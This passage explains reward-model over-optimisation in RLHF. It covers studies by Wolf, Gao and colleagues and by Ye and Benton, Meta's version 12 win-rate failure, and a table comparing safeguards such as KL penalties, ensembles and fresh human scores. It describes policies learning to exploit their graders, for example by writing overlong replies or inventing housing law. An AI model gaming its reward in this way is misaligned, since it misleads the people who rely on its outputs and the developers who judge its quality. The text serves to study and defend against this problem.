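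Restarting also discards the good behaviour the policy has learned. Only the comparisons and the better reward model carry over to the next round, which starts again from the base policy, so the policy can improve only as much as a single training run allows. This makes restarting the least flexible option. The blend improved considerably with a reward model of 160 million parameters, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might eventually match or beat restarting.

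The experiment does not show whether several short rounds add up as the formula predicts, because the restarted policies did not accumulate distance from round to round and the continued policies had often trained well past the peak before new comparisons arrived.

### What a simulated teacher leaves out

Fatigue, changes of mind and disagreements between colleagues don't affect the simulated teacher's judgements in these studies. In the 2022 study, it always chose the reply with the higher gold score, however small the difference. With real teachers, the drift and inconsistency described in earlier sections could erase some of the improvement in later rounds.

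A simulated teacher and the reward model trained on its labels may also make the same mistakes, because both are language models. This would make the learned reward look more accurate than it would with human teachers.

The study's most important omission is the difference between what teachers choose and what is good, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge as their main limitation. It shows in one of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and a long sentence about potholes at 0.55, so the pothole answer is better by the study's definition.

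Training in rounds can help the reward model match its teachers' scores more closely, but it cannot correct the teachers' mistakes, such as tenants' approval of the invented boiler law.

### Version 12 at Meta

The clearest example of over-optimisation in a product is version 12 of Meta's character model. Before release, Nie and colleagues used a reward model to compare each new version's replies with its predecessor's. Version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on user traffic, the highest figure for any version, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the test on live users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

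They conclude that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. Since then, their guideline has been to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally near 60%. They say that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, which their own figures contradict, and that the recovery in engagement validates the approach.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
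|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic, and they had the two largest gains in breadth. A strict limit of 65% would have blocked them both. Elsewhere, Nie and colleagues mention a limit of 70%, which would have blocked only version 12. The table is consistent with any limit between 68.1% and 70.7%, but that narrow gap separates one of the best versions from the worst, and with a single failure it could easily be a coincidence. (The table also shows a small loss of breadth for version 8, within the margin of error, so six versions raised both measures,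 not seven as the paper's summary has it.)

The gap between the two win rates was a better warning. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. A rule based on the gap would have caught the failure without blocking any successful version, but it too is based on only one case and was devised after seeing the results.

The meaning of the gap is also unclear, because Nie and colleagues sometimes describe the two figures as win rates on different conversations and sometimes as results from reward models trained on different conversations. If the first description is right, version 12 improved on one kind of prompt and got worse on another, whereas the second would mean that two reward models rated it differently.

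The true loss in depth may have been tiny, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −5.6% to −0.2%. But the reward model had predicted a greater improvement from version 12's replies than from any other version's, and users showed no sign of one. The case is good evidence that a high learned reward can be misleading in a real product, though it does little to support any particular limit.

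### Stopping to ask an expert

A developer who regularly measures quality doesn't have to guess a safe limit. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, train a policy on a cheap grader's scores and occasionally consult an expert. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write short stories. Another copy of Qwen graded the stories during training, and Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, served as the expert. For each story, it wrote a critique and gave a score out of 100.

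One version of the method detects over-optimisation as follows:

1. The expert grades a set of stories. From ten of them, a strong model writes a *rubric*, a detailed set of instructions for the cheap grader. It does this 20 times, and the three rubrics that best match the expert's scores provide the reward.
2. The policy trains for 50 steps.
3. The expert grades about 100 new stories. If the average score has not dropped by a standard deviation or more since the last check, training continues.
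4. If it has, training stops, the expert grades stories from the current policy, and the process starts again with new rubrics.

If the standard deviation refers to the uncertainty in the measured change, this is a sensitive alarm that would go off by chance in about 16% of checks even if the stories were no worse. That may be reasonable, because a false alarm only leads to some extra grading, whereas Ye and Benton found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse. Over-optimisation also began at very different points in runs that differed only in their random seed, so a fixed number of steps is a poor substitute for checking.

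The results of this version were disappointing. For comparison, Ye and Benton first trained a policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised the average score by 39 points. Training with the cheap grader achieved 8% of that gain without rubrics and at most 35% with them. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert gradings, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training, mostly to choose rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Later rubrics added little, because changing the instructions did not correct the grader enough once the policy had learned to exploit it.

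A second version worked much better. It fine-tunes the cheap grader on the expert's critiques and scores, and refreshes it after a fixed number of steps instead of detecting over-optimisation.

| Expert gradings at the start | Expert gradings per refresh | Steps between refreshes | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
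| 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |

The paper's abstract describes stopping at over-optimisation, but refreshing on a schedule gave the best results. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research, fine-tuning achieved the full gain with a tenth of the expert gradings. Rubrics did no better on this task than the original grader, which had already reached 39%.

The written critiques did more than the scores to prevent over-optimisation. When the grader was fine-tuned only on scores, over-optimisation occurred within 200 steps of every refresh, even with as much data as in the largest setup. Fine-tuning on critiques alone worked as well as fine-tuning on both.

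Refreshing also trained the grader on the replies it was most likely to misjudge. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, training a policy to raise its reward also produces replies that expose the reward model's errors, which are the examples the reward model needs. In line with this, Ye and Benton found that a new policy trained from scratch could achieve the full gain with a grader that had been through two or three rounds, but not with the first grader, which had seen only the base policy's stories.

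These policies continued from their latest checkpoint without the collapse that Wolf and colleagues saw. The models were larger and the fine-tuned graders harder to exploit, so the policies may not have gone as far wrong before each refresh. But one or two runs per method on two tasks are not strong evidence that continuing is safe.

The main obstacle to using the method with people is the time it takes. If an expert needs 20 minutes to read and critique a story, one check of 100 stories takes 33 hours, and the 3,000 gradings for the rubrics take 1,000 hours. The fine-tuning setup that needed the fewest gradings used as few as a twentieth of those used in direct training, which implies about 7,500 gradings, or 2,500 hours. Human experts would also disagree with one another, whereas this simulated expert's scores for the same story usually varied by only 4 or 5 points.

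### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it limits or detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Limits how far the policy moves from the reference model | Overrated replies that were already common |
| Several reward models used together | Reduces the effect of errors that only some of them make | Errors they share |
| A second reward model for evaluation | Detects gains that only the first model recognises | Errors both models make |
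| Early stopping | Limits how long the policy can exploit the reward model | The right moment, unless something else measures quality |
| Fresh human scores | Detect when teachers no longer agree with the learned reward | Teachers' own mistakes |

A KL penalty adds little computation and needs no new labels. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, it worked like early stopping. At any given KL distance, policies trained with the penalty had a higher learned reward than those trained without it, but the same gold reward. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

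An *ensemble*, or group of reward models, helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three of them score a page-long message to Ines's landlord 9, 3 and 4, and the short, friendly message 6, 6 and 5. The first model alone would favour the long message, but the short one has the higher average and the higher minimum. Using the average or the minimum wouldn't help if all three models had learned that longer is better. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, ensembles of reward models with 70 million parameters added little. With 160 million, they came close to the best method by the fourth round. However, an ensemble slows the policy's training because every model has to score every reply.

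A separate reward model for evaluation avoids that drawback, since it only has to judge finished versions. Training also doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting it. Its independence from the reward model used in training matters more than its design. For example, Meta's second reward model, trained on the same annotators' preferences as the first, scored version 12 above its predecessor in 66.8% of cases and so missed the problem that the win rate on internal traffic revealed.

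The learned reward cannot show when to stop training, because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. A limit on the win rate, such as Meta's, stops training when the learned reward has improved by a set amount. This limit is easy to apply but, as versions 11 and 14 show, it can stop a policy that is still improving.

Fresh human scores are the only safeguard in the table that compares the policy with what teachers actually want. For short chat replies, collecting them need not take long. If people preferred a new checkpoint to the previous one in only 40% of comparisons, about 190 comparisons would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the decline, which is just over three hours' work at a minute each. The developer could keep a modest KL penalty throughout training, score every checkpoint with a second reward model, and ask people to compare replies at regular intervals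 and whenever the two reward models disagree.

The choice of people then matters more than their number. Tenants could tell if the policy started writing page-long messages or filling them with emojis. The developer would need a housing lawyer, or someone with time to look up the law, to tell if it had learned to invent housing law.
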